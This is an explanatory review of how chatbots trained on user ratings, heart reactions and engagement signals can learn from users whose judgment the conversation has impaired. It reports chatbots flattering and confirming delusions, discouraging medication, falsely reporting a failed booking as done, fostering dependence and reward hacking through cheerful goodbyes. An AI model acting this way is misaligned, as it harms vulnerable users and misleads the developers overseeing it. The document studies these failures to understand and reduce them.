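# Training AI models on user feedback when the interaction has impaired the user's judgment

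## User feedback and how a conversation can impair the person giving it

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on user feedback, which includes signals people give on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, and signals the developer infers from their behaviour, such as a return visit the next day. This practice assumes that people can judge the replies they receive. Some people sometimes can't, and the chatbot can be part of the reason. A conversation can mislead someone, feed a delusion or make the person dependent on the product, and that same person then supplies the feedback.

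*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of manic behaviour. He had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event, had slept about five hours in six nights, and had spent long periods talking to ChatGPT, which was then running OpenAI's GPT-4o model. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected. When he asked whether his insights could make him a billionaire, ChatGPT told him he had "a billion-pound brain", and in other replies it offered branding ideas for taking his revelations to the public. Some replies were more cautious, advising him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. Others discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic drug that doctors had prescribed, and he refused it, partly because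 of that advice. The hospital detained him because he lacked the capacity to consent to admission.

Suppose the man in the case report had given a thumbs-up to the reply about the billion-pound brain. The report doesn't mention any ratings, and it describes the drugs as a likelier cause of the episode than the chatbot, but he could easily have given one. The developer's records would then show a satisfied customer. Some weeks later, at home, he was calling the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis" and could see that the conversations had amplified his ideas, but the rating would have remained unchanged. Such cases are numerous in absolute terms. Shah and Morrin cite a 2025 OpenAI estimate, based on automated analysis, that 0.07% of weekly users, about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

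### From a rating to a changed model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines how reinforcement learning changes a model. The model receives a prompt and generates responses, reward signals score each response, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. People cannot score every response that training produces, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, on a limited number of human ratings to predict how a person would rate each response.

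The standard version works on pairs, and Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, set out its mathematics. A rater sees two responses, a and b, to the same prompt x and picks one. The developer assumes that the probability of picking a is σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where r is the score to be learned and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting r means finding scores under which the recorded choices are as probable as possible. The developer then trains the policy, meaning the chatbot model itself, to obtain high scores, less a penalty of strength β for drifting from the model it started as. If training succeeds completely, the odds of a against b become

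new odds = old odds × exp((r(x,a) − r(x,b)) / β).

If the starting model produces two replies equally often and 73% of raters prefer the first, the gap between their scores is 1. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the first reply over the second by e², about 7.4. The trained model then produces the first reply 88% of the time when it produces either, which is more than the 73% of raters who preferred it.

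A thumbs-up rates one reply without comparing it to another. One way to use this feedback is to train a classifier to predict it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta did this for the social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One model predicted, from the conversation and the latest reply, whether the user would give a thumbs-up, and another predicted whether the user would write again within ten minutes. Meta used these predictions to help select sample replies for further training. Its main reward came from paid raters' comparisons, because the team judged that a model could too easily exploit the predictions of user behaviour if it were trained on them directly with reinforcement learning.

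The other way uses no reward model. The KTO method of Ethayarajh and colleagues takes single replies labelled desirable or undesirable. Relative to the starting model, training raises the probability of desirable replies and lowers that of undesirable ones. These shifts are measured against a baseline for how far the model has moved overall, and the benefit from each example levels off as the shift grows. In models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimisation, a common technique that needs pairs of replies. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data already have the form KTO needs, which is why Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used it for the experiments with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

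By either route, the manic man's thumbs-up becomes one positive label, which has little effect by itself. But if many people in his state reward the same kind of reply, a model can learn to answer grandiose messages with admiration.

Feedback can also reach the model quickly. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that Cursor, which makes programming tools, turns users' responses to its coding model into rewards and can release an updated version every five hours, so someone's reaction in the morning may have contributed to the model they use that afternoon. Later corrections are harder to use. When a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic keeps the whole conversation with the rating for up to five years and may train on it, but first separates it from the user's identity and does not combine it with their other conversations. This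 protects privacy, but it also means that if the user returns a month later and describes the advice as a disaster, the developer cannot link the complaint to the original rating.

### Users and annotators

Annotators, whom developers pay to judge responses, mostly assess conversations they took no part in, so any effect a reply had was on someone else. At Meta, many annotators read a description of the chatbot's character, the conversation so far and the latest replies, then answered questions or ranked the replies.

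Users know what their request was for and live with the consequences of the reply. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a person who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. No annotator could have faulted the first recipe for not being vegan. They extracted complaints and corrections from real conversations, kept those that would apply to anyone asking the same question, and had models revise the criticised replies with and without the user's comment. A larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it; for a smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%. An AI judge assessed whether the problem was fixed, but it agreed only weakly with a human checker on these conversations, so the exact percentages deserve little trust. The comments also helped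 models fix deliberately planted errors, on which the judge and the human checker agreed well.

When an AI judge compared the two revisions in real cases where only the one informed by the user had solved the problem, it chose that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. A developer who drops user feedback and relies on AI judges therefore loses useful information. This feedback consisted of written comments, though, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries far less information. Williams and colleagues point out that user feedback also costs the developer nothing to collect and could lead to a product that adapts to each person.

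This adaptation is dangerous because a model can learn which users to flatter in the same way it learns which users want vegan recipes. The model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge a response, so training can find only tricks that work on annotators in general. Annotators who chat with the model, as some of Meta's did, are a partial exception because they also reveal things about themselves. By contrast, users have often disclosed their moods, plans, loneliness or a diagnosis by the time they rate a response, and the model can learn to treat them differently according to these cues.

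### Three ways a rating fails

A rating can be unreliable because the user lacks information about what happened, because a condition has temporarily impaired their judgment, or because the model has changed their beliefs, attachments or preferences. The appropriate remedy depends on the cause, and so does whether the user would later disown the rating.

**Missing information.** In one scenario that Williams and colleagues constructed, a user asks an assistant to book a ticket. The booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see, and the assistant reports success. The pleased user gives a good rating. The user's judgment is sound, and anyone in the same position would be fooled. Users are almost certain to disown such a rating once they learn the missing fact, whether at check-in or, when advice causes harm slowly, months later. But some users never learn it. For example, a user who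 never hears of a better treatment that a reply left out has no reason to take the rating back.

**A temporary condition.** Psychosis, intoxication and acute grief can distort judgment whatever the chatbot does. A person in one of these states may have every relevant fact and still weigh the facts badly. Recovery usually brings second thoughts, though it may not be steady. After his first hospital stay, the man in the case report could say that he had been psychotic. When he later entered a private unit, he was mildly manic again and had poor insight, but clinicians judged him capable of refusing his medication. A person may therefore be fit to make some judgments and unfit to make others at the same time.

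Grief is harder to classify. Shah and Morrin mention an earlier patient who came to believe that she was in contact with a dead relative through ChatGPT. She would probably reject that belief once she recovered. But a bereaved person who had no delusion and found comfort in a chatbot's imitation of a parent might always stand by their rating, and it is not obvious that they would be mistaken.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use the term "cognitive state" for everything that affects how a person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and stress that an AI system's actions can alter it. In their example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse her future requests for junk food. But its training has rewarded her future satisfaction, which it can raise more by soothing her worries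 about health than by urging her to keep to the diet. She ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. She is not ill, and her approval is sincere. She does not disown it, although she would have been appalled by it when she made her original request.

Later regret is thus a poor test when the influence has lasted. Sometimes the influence wears off. A user quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) had been "deeply convinced" by ChatGPT's flattery that a project would succeed, then gave it up and felt foolish for trusting the praise.

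Real cases combine these causes. The man with the billion-pound brain was manic from drugs, but he also wrote afterwards that he had begun to feel attached to the chatbot and had ignored his family, friends and doctors. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that such episodes arise when existing vulnerabilities and heavy use meet a chatbot's sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and its false statements. This mechanism is provisional, but chatbots often encouraged users in the delusional conversations analysed in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), where 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user. Ordinary conversations may be quite different.

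The false booking confirmation is another borderline case, because it also changes what the user believes. A practical test is to imagine showing the user the error log. If the user would then reverse their rating, they only lacked information. A user whose outlook or attachments have changed may read the log and explain it away.

### Endogenous feedback, noise and sabotage

Researchers who study prediction call a change in the data endogenous when the learner's own actions cause it, rather than seasons, markets or new policies (*Partially Performative Prediction*, 2026). *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) extends the idea to cases where deploying a policy changes the reward function itself. User feedback is endogenous when the model being rated has changed the beliefs, mood or preferences of the person giving it.

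Let R_θ(x,y) be the rating that a person in cognitive state θ gives to reply y after prompt x. If θ is fixed, a policy can raise its average rating only by producing replies that this person rates more highly. If θ depends on the policy, the policy can also raise the average by changing θ, and the average alone doesn't show which has happened. The drugs may fully account for a manic user's state, so the user's rating is endogenous only to the extent that the chatbot deepened or prolonged that state.

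Random noise is a milder problem because training can tolerate a good deal of it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. They chose the same side for 73.9% of their strong preferences but only 58.6% of their slight ones. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair, then trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed and another on one randomly chosen opinion per pair. On test pairs with unanimous verdicts, the two models were right 70.9% and 71.0% of the time, compared with 66.8% for an untrained baseline.

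A hypothetical example shows how endogenous feedback differs from random noise. Suppose 60% of users approve of a frank chatbot and 40% approve of a flattering one. If a random fifth of the ratings are reversed, the figures become 56% and 44%. The gap is narrower, but the frank chatbot still ranks first, and more ratings would make that clearer. Suppose instead that the ratings have no noise, but weeks of flattery leave half of the flattering chatbot's users in a state in which 90% of them approve of it. Its overall approval rises to 65%, above the frank chatbot's 60%. More ratings would make the 65% more precise but would not correct the ranking.

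A steady bias does not average out either. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews research finding that raters favour responses that are longer or that agree with the user, and that they overestimate how factual assertive responses are. But a developer can measure a stable preference for length once and correct for it in later versions. When the model itself changes users' judgment, a correction estimated on users of one version may be wrong for the next, because that version will have changed its users differently.

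Some people deliberately sabotage training by rating harmful replies highly so that the model will produce more of them. Williams and colleagues list this possibility among the reasons for bad feedback. Saboteurs have no reason to disown their ratings, but a developer can look for them as it would for fraud, by checking for coordinated accounts or ratings that don't fit the rater's other behaviour. Such checks would tend to miss a person whom the chatbot has won over, because that person is sincere and consistent, and probably a regular customer.

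*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a generator trained repeatedly on its users' choices. In each round, users pick their favourites from the generator's outputs, the next version trains on those picks, and the users' preferences then shift slightly towards what the new version typically produces. If training uses only these picks, an output with a large enough head start eventually becomes the only one the generator produces, and users' preferences settle on its features. Which output this is depends on where the process began. If a large enough share of the training data in every round comes from outside, the process reaches the same stable outcome wherever it starts. The model assumes that preferences drift. The experiments used small image and text generators and did not measure drift in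 people, so they do not show how strongly real users' preferences drift or in response to what.

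## Choosing a signal: what thumbs-ups, reactions and return visits measure

Despite these risks, developers have good reasons to train on user feedback. It costs almost nothing to collect, there is far more of it than they could pay annotators to produce, and it contains information that annotators and AI judges miss. But no signal directly measures whether a reply was good for the person who received it. Hearts, complaints and return visits each measure something else, and they are unreliable in different ways.

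### What users notice

Written comments help models repair faulty replies, but most products ask only for a thumb up or down. In a further experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good replies and had models repair them with comments of varying detail. A small model fixed 49% of the errors with no comment, 60% with a comment that something was wrong, 66% with one that identified the problem and 81% with one that gave the solution. A larger model, which could find most of the errors by itself, fixed 86%, 90%, 93% and 96% respectively. A thumbs-down conveys about as much as the comment that something is wrong, so even this crude signal can help. But a real user's complaint may be mistaken, while the comments in the experiment were nearly always right because the model that planted each error also wrote the comments on it.

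User feedback also adds the most information where AI judges are least accurate. When the larger model chose between a repaired reply and an unrepaired one, it was right 88% of the time on errors it could fix unaided, and 72% on errors it could fix only with the comment.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, built reward models entirely from users' follow-up messages in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They had an AI model classify 10,000 of these messages. About 82% didn't evaluate the previous reply, 17% complained or corrected something, and 1% were positive. They then sorted a larger set into five levels of satisfaction, discarded the neutral level and kept about 186,000 labelled replies.

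The larger of the two resulting reward models, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.7% on a hard test of whether a reward model prefers the correct answer despite misleading cues such as length and style. The best of eight conventional reward models, some with almost nine times as many parameters, scored 62.8%. The 8-billion-parameter model did worse than most of them on an older, easier benchmark. Peng and colleagues also used it to train a chatbot, which raised the chatbot's average score over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6. Training with a conventional reward model raised it to 60.4. Ordinary users' remarks therefore contain enough information to train a competitive reward model, at least after heavy cleaning.

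Part of that cleaning dealt with refusals. Users often complain when a chatbot properly declines a dangerous request, and a reward model trained on labels from these complaints learns that refusing is bad. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the data. The correction raised the smaller reward model's accuracy on requests that a chatbot should refuse from 29% to 90%, but lowered its accuracy on harmless requests from 97% to 72%. A few hundred labels that all err in the same direction can evidently determine how a reward model scores a whole class of replies. Ratings from people in crisis might also be few and err in the same direction, although Peng and colleagues did not test this.

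Because praise is so rare, relevant follow-up questions were also counted as mild approval. This is reasonable when someone is learning about tax law. But if a manic man believes his brain has been perfected and keeps asking about it, each follow-up question counts as approval of the previous reply.

Even in everyday conversations, continuing to chat is weak evidence of satisfaction. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,058 people to write private notes on their reactions while they chatted with one of 20 models. The notes revealed about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, while the messages in the same conversations revealed 450. People mostly went on to extend the task they had started, whatever their private reaction. Some may have kept typing because they came from a paid research panel and had ten minutes for each task, but people who need an answer also have reasons to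 continue after a poor reply.

### Heart reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training on a single reaction, the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply by pressing and holding it. Users do this for about 0.1% of replies. The hearts cluster in conversations the team classed as "AI bonding", recommendations and personal writing, and users often leave one as they say goodbye.

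Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They admit that the choice often begins with "vibes". For long-term evidence they used retention, the share of users still active after a set period. They ran a regression relating each user's first-day reactions to whether that user was active between days 8 and 14, controlling for factors such as the number of prompts sent. Users whose first-day feedback ratio for hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of retention. The same difference for thumbs-ups went with 5% higher odds, and for thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds.

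This is weak evidence for training on hearts. People who are already enthusiastic may leave more hearts and come back more often, whatever the chatbot does. Ten percentage points is also an odd scale, because it is about a hundred times the average rate of hearts. Retention is a doubtful measure of satisfaction, since people who have become dependent on a chatbot also come back.

The team then trained a classifier on a million replies, a tenth of which had received a heart, to predict whether a user would leave one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version received from real users. The classifier predicted hearts very well but was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. One reply it scored highly ended by telling the user to "know you're loved".

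In the final stage, Meta trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three used a helpfulness reward with weight 0.7 and a safety reward with weight 0.3, both learned from annotators. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the versions in an A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each version.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
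|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score fell by 4% at the lower weight and by 16% at the higher one, and both versions broke safety rules more often on a set of adversarial prompts, though Han and colleagues describe helpfulness and safety as largely maintained. The gain in hearts was small in absolute terms, from 0.1% of replies to 0.128%. If the link to retention in the regression were causal, a gain of that size would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02%.

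The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but did not get longer. The model also learned to say goodbye before the conversation was over. In the training data, a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average reply to have a heart, because users tend to leave hearts when a pleasant conversation ends. With the highest weight on hearts, the model overused phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and answered one user's gibberish with a string of farewells. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

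The goodbyes were easy to spot because they were absurd. A warmer manner towards lonely people would be much harder to recognise as a fault. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Those increases may reflect better comfort, stronger attachment or both, and we can't tell which from the number of hearts.

Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a proper one, so the classifier here also gave some proper refusals low scores. Meta tried to remove such examples with a small safety classifier, saw little improvement, and left the data mostly unfiltered, relying on the separate safety reward to compensate. Peng and colleagues achieved a much larger improvement by correcting 572 labels. This may be because they could look for unjustified complaints, whereas Meta's data counted every reply without a heart as a failure, including proper refusals that nobody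 had complained about. Neither team tested this explanation.

### Training for engagement

Other developers have optimized directly for usage. An engagement signal measures how much people use a product, for example by the length of their conversations. Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, published an early account of training on such signals, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained reward models on three kinds of label: whether the user wrote again, whether the user asked the chatbot to regenerate the reply, and how many stars the user gave. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message, usually four, and sent the one with the highest predicted score. Conversations grew by up to 70%.

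Stars were a weaker target than the other labels. Reward models that predicted at least two or at least three stars made conversations 9% and 10% longer, while one that predicted four stars added only about 1%, perhaps because 84% of ratings were four stars. Which of the other two labels produced the better chatbot depended on whether usage was measured by conversation length or retention. Choosing replies that users were likely to answer made conversations 24% longer and raised retention after 30 days by 12%, while choosing replies that users were unlikely to regenerate made conversations only 4% longer but raised retention by 25%. Combining the labels gave the best retention, 30% above the baseline.

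Meta's CharacterFlywheel project for social chatbots, which began in 2024, also had engagement as its stated goal. In week-long A/B tests, Nie and colleagues measured breadth, the average share of the test period in which users were active, and depth, the average amount of use among people who used the product at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on the previous version, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

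Depth can be misleading because it leaves out everyone who stayed away. If five people send 10 messages each and five send 50, the average is 30. If the five light users leave, it rises to 50, although nobody is using the product more. Breadth would fall in that case, revealing the loss. But a version that lost a few casual users while bringing dependent ones back every day could raise both figures.

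The team used predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up to help select training examples. It also tried predicting hearts, thumbs-downs and written comments, but did not use those predictions. Nie and colleagues give four reasons why such predictive models were unsuitable for direct optimisation.

Users often ignored an early clarifying question and gave the thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed. A model trained on these ratings learned to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tended to give thumbs-ups at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so the signal favoured sycophancy. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, which let a model predict ratings from the type of activity instead of the quality of the reply. Finally, the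 predictions depended too much on the mood of earlier messages, since a user who was already delighted would probably approve of whatever came next.

All four biases would appear even if every user were thinking clearly. The last is a particular problem when the chatbot has helped to create the user's mood, because a flattering reply early in a conversation can then lead the user to approve of later replies that do not deserve it.

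Training pushed the score too far in version 12. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored the new version's replies above the old version's 70.7% of the time, compared with a win rate of 50% to 65% for versions that did well. On prompts from internal testers, the win rate was only 43.7%. In the live test, breadth rose only 0.05% and depth fell 2.9%. Emoji use had also jumped. Meta afterwards tried to keep the win rate below 65%, ideally at 60%, and later versions raised engagement again.

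This safeguard catches a model that scores well with the reward model and bores people, but a model that keeps people talking by making them dependent would pass the live test.

### Why usage can rise while value falls

Longer use often means that people like a product more. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain why it sometimes means the opposite, even when a company wants only to benefit its users. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

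Their mathematical model describes a person viewing a series of items, which could be posts, videos or a chatbot's replies. Two sides of the person share control. The impulsive side moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, which happens with probability p. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. The model treats the reflective side's interests as the person's real interests. That side gains an average value v from each item while its interest lasts, and after each item its interest survives with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the person could have been doing. If the person uses the product at all, then

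expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In each line, the part containing q covers the items the person wanted. The part containing p covers the items they viewed after they would rather have stopped, which take up time but bring no value.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1, q is 0.8, and nothing appeals to impulse, so p is 0. The average session lasts 5 items and is worth 2.5 to the user. If the developer makes every reply end on a teasing question, raising p to 2/3, sessions grow to 7 items but their value falls to 0.5. If the developer instead makes the replies interesting for longer, raising q to 6/7 and leaving p at 0, sessions also grow to 7 items, but their value rises to 3.5. A developer who looks only at average session length can't distinguish the first change, which cuts the session's value to the user by 80%, from the second,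 which raises it by 40%.

If p rises further, to 3/4, a session would last 8 items and be worth −0.5. The reflective side foresees this and stops opening the product. The developer sees engagement improve with every change until the user abruptly quits.

Something that appeals to impulse can still be good for people. Kleinberg and colleagues also analyze a case where more tempting items are more valuable. In that case, usage and value rise together only up to a point. A developer needs evidence besides usage, such as users' answers to direct questions, to know which side of that point a product is on.

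In this model, the user's reflective side decides whether to open the product. Return visits are then a better guide to value than session length, which fits Chai's finding that the replies best at prolonging conversations were not the best at bringing people back. But the model assumes that people can predict how much good a visit will do them, and that using the product doesn't change what they want. The second assumption is why Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish their account from theories of addiction. Someone who has grown attached to a chatbot, or who believes it has revealed a mission to them, may return every day after careful reflection, so their return visits can be as misleading as long sessions.

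### Who is counted

Training usually counts each rating equally, and some people give far more ratings than others. Suppose 50 of a product's 1,000 users are dependent on it. If each dependent user gives 20 ratings and everyone else gives one, the dependent users are 5% of users but supply 1,000 of the 1,950 ratings, or 51%.

Suppose also that 90% of the dependent users' ratings favour a clingy style of reply, while only 30% of the other users' ratings do. The clingy style then gets 61% of all ratings, although only about 33% of users prefer it. These numbers are invented and are not evidence that dependent people rate more often or more generously. Each rating in the example accurately reports what the user felt, but counting 20 ratings by one person like ratings by 20 people distorts the result. A developer can correct this by weighting the ratings if it knows which ones came from the same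 person.

Signals drawn from behaviour can make the imbalance worse. Chai's simplest labelling rule counted a reply as engaging if the user answered it, so only the last reply in a conversation was labelled negative. A user who leaves after five replies supplies four positive labels and one negative, while a user who stays up all night for 200 replies supplies 199 positive labels and one negative. The longer someone is unable to stop, the more labels they contribute and the larger the share that are positive.

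To limit over-representation, Nie and colleagues allowed no single chatbot character to supply more than 3% of the selected conversations, but they list no similar limit for a single user. They also tried to train on hard cases by choosing the prompts whose replies had the lowest average reward scores. This gave them four times too many role-play and romantic conversations, because long conversations scored lower for reasons unrelated to difficulty. They then switched to the prompts whose replies varied most in score.

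The same problem affects A/B tests. In Meta's test of heart reactions, a baseline rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 hearts per million prompts, compared with about 1,097 for the version that put less weight on hearts. A few dozen devoted users could account for the difference of 97. Han and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19% for this gain, but they treated every prompt as independent, even though one person may send many. If a few people left many of the hearts, the true uncertainty is larger.

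Collecting feedback from many users can improve a reward model as well as reduce any one user's influence on it. Peng and colleagues trained reward models on datasets of equal size, one drawn from ten times as many users as the other, and the models trained on data from more users did consistently better.

### Comparing the signals

Missing information, a temporary condition or the model's influence can compromise any of these signals, but to different degrees. A person can approve of a false answer within seconds, before checking it, while a habit of returning takes longer to form, so the chatbot has more time to influence it. None of the companies measured these differences, so the last column below is based on how each signal works.

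| Signal | What it measures | Delay | Most serious distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or star rating | Approval of one reply, often the final answer in a conversation | Seconds to minutes | Missing information: the user rates an answer before learning whether it was true or worked |
| Thumbs-down | Annoyance or disappointment, including at proper refusals | Seconds to minutes | Temporary condition: a manic or intoxicated person may resent caution |
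| Heart reaction | Warmth, gratitude or a friendly goodbye | Seconds to minutes | Model's influence: attachment makes affectionate replies more welcome |
| Written complaint or correction | A fault that the user noticed | The next message, or later in the conversation | Missing information: users can't correct an error they don't know about |
| Request to regenerate a reply | Dissatisfaction with one reply, or a wish for a different answer | Seconds to minutes | Temporary condition: a deluded person may keep trying until a reply agrees |
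| Continuing the conversation | Interest, an unfinished task or difficulty stopping | Up to ten minutes in Meta's version | Temporary condition: mania and sleeplessness can prolong a conversation |
| Return visits and retention | Usefulness, habit or attachment | A day to a month | Model's influence: dependence brings people back |

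## How people rate conversations that mislead them or make them dependent

The last column of that table is based on reasoning about how each signal works, but some researchers have studied the ratings themselves. The largest study is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The researchers examined 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025, then more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

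### Ratings of Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for three kinds of harm. In reality distortion, a conversation leads someone to believe something false. In value-judgment distortion, the user lets the chatbot settle a moral question and adopts a judgment that does not reflect their own values. In action distortion, the user lets the chatbot decide or write something that matters to them, and so acts against their values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could persuade this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above a forest they care about, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

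A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the team mostly measured the potential for distortion. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential for reality distortion, such as confirming a delusion about a government plot, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer, but each still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. About 1 in 300 conversations showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in acute crisis. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those on software. These rates are rough. Over 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but a grade that is one level off can mistake a moderate case for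 a severe one, or the reverse.

Among rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. This held for all three kinds of distortion and across subject areas.

The team also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred. Some users had visibly adopted false beliefs, telling Claude that it had opened their eyes, and had acted on them by ending relationships, sending confrontational messages or preparing public announcements. Most continued to express these beliefs, and these conversations received more thumbs-ups than average. Ratings were well below average when users had gone against their own values by acting on Claude's words or moral judgments. Many people who had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners or relatives regretted it immediately, and some wrote, "It wasn't me."

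The people who gave low ratings had realised that something was wrong. Their ratings do not show that people generally rate accurately once they have lived with the consequences, since many of the people with false beliefs had also acted and still approved. The method also makes low ratings likely among people who took distorted actions, because regret was one of the main signs the classifier used to recognise those actions.

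Suppose 100 people send a break-up message that a chatbot wrote, and 40 of them later regret it. If only ten return to the same conversation to say so, the classifier finds only those ten, and most of them will probably have left a thumbs-down. The other 30 look like satisfied users. The low ratings therefore show that people who complain in the conversation also tend to leave a thumbs-down, but they are weak evidence of how misled users as a whole rate the chatbot.

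The high ratings are also limited as evidence. Sharma and colleagues had one rating for each whole conversation, so they could not tell which reply had pleased the user, and no one rated an alternative reply. A frightened person who believes that colleagues are spying on them might give a thumbs-up because the chatbot was patient, and might have rated an equally patient reply that questioned the belief just as highly. The ratings do show that distortion does not put many people off, because approval should have fallen if users had noticed it and disliked it.

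Users also help to produce these conversations. In the most common pattern of reality distortion, the user asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user then made a larger claim based on it. Most of these conversations escalated. Conversations in which people asked for moral verdicts or ready-made messages were steadier, with people repeatedly returning for more. A thumbs-up at the end of any of these conversations partly means that the user got what they asked for.

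The people who leave ratings may also change over time. The share of rated conversations with potential for distortion rose during 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not isolate the cause, but one explanation they suggest is that as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people complain about broken code or wrong answers, so personal conversations make up more of the remaining feedback. A developer's ratings could then increasingly come from vulnerable people even if its users had not changed.

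### Does a reward model share the users' taste?

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model built for training would score distorting replies higher than others. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations meant to elicit such replies and kept the 360 that did so most reliably. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 possible replies. The researchers then drew N of these and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Raising N selects more strongly for replies with high scores, much as longer training would. The share of distorting replies should therefore rise with N if the reward model tends to score them higher than other replies, and fall if it tends to score them lower.

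The share of distorting replies barely changed. This reward model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it did not show the strong preference for distortion that users' thumbs ratings might have suggested. But it also did little to discourage distortion, even though less distorting replies were available. A reward model that always chose a less distorting reply when one was available would have lowered the share.

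The test used artificial prompts, and the AI grader sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference. It also sometimes judged two replies with identical advice differently because one had added a phrase such as "but you know best". The test could easily have missed small effects in either direction.

### Experiments with agreeable chatbots

Experiments can supply the comparison that the Claude ratings lack by randomly assigning people to different replies. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute, such as a quarrel over household chores, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their conduct. The disputes came from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the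 poster to be in the wrong, though GPT-4o had sided with the poster. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

The table gives the estimated effect of the approving reply compared with the disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that one was right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the reply | Intention to use it again |
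|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

People preferred the chatbot that took their side in a quarrel and trusted it more, and many called it objective or fair. A single exchange was enough to change their view of the quarrel. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

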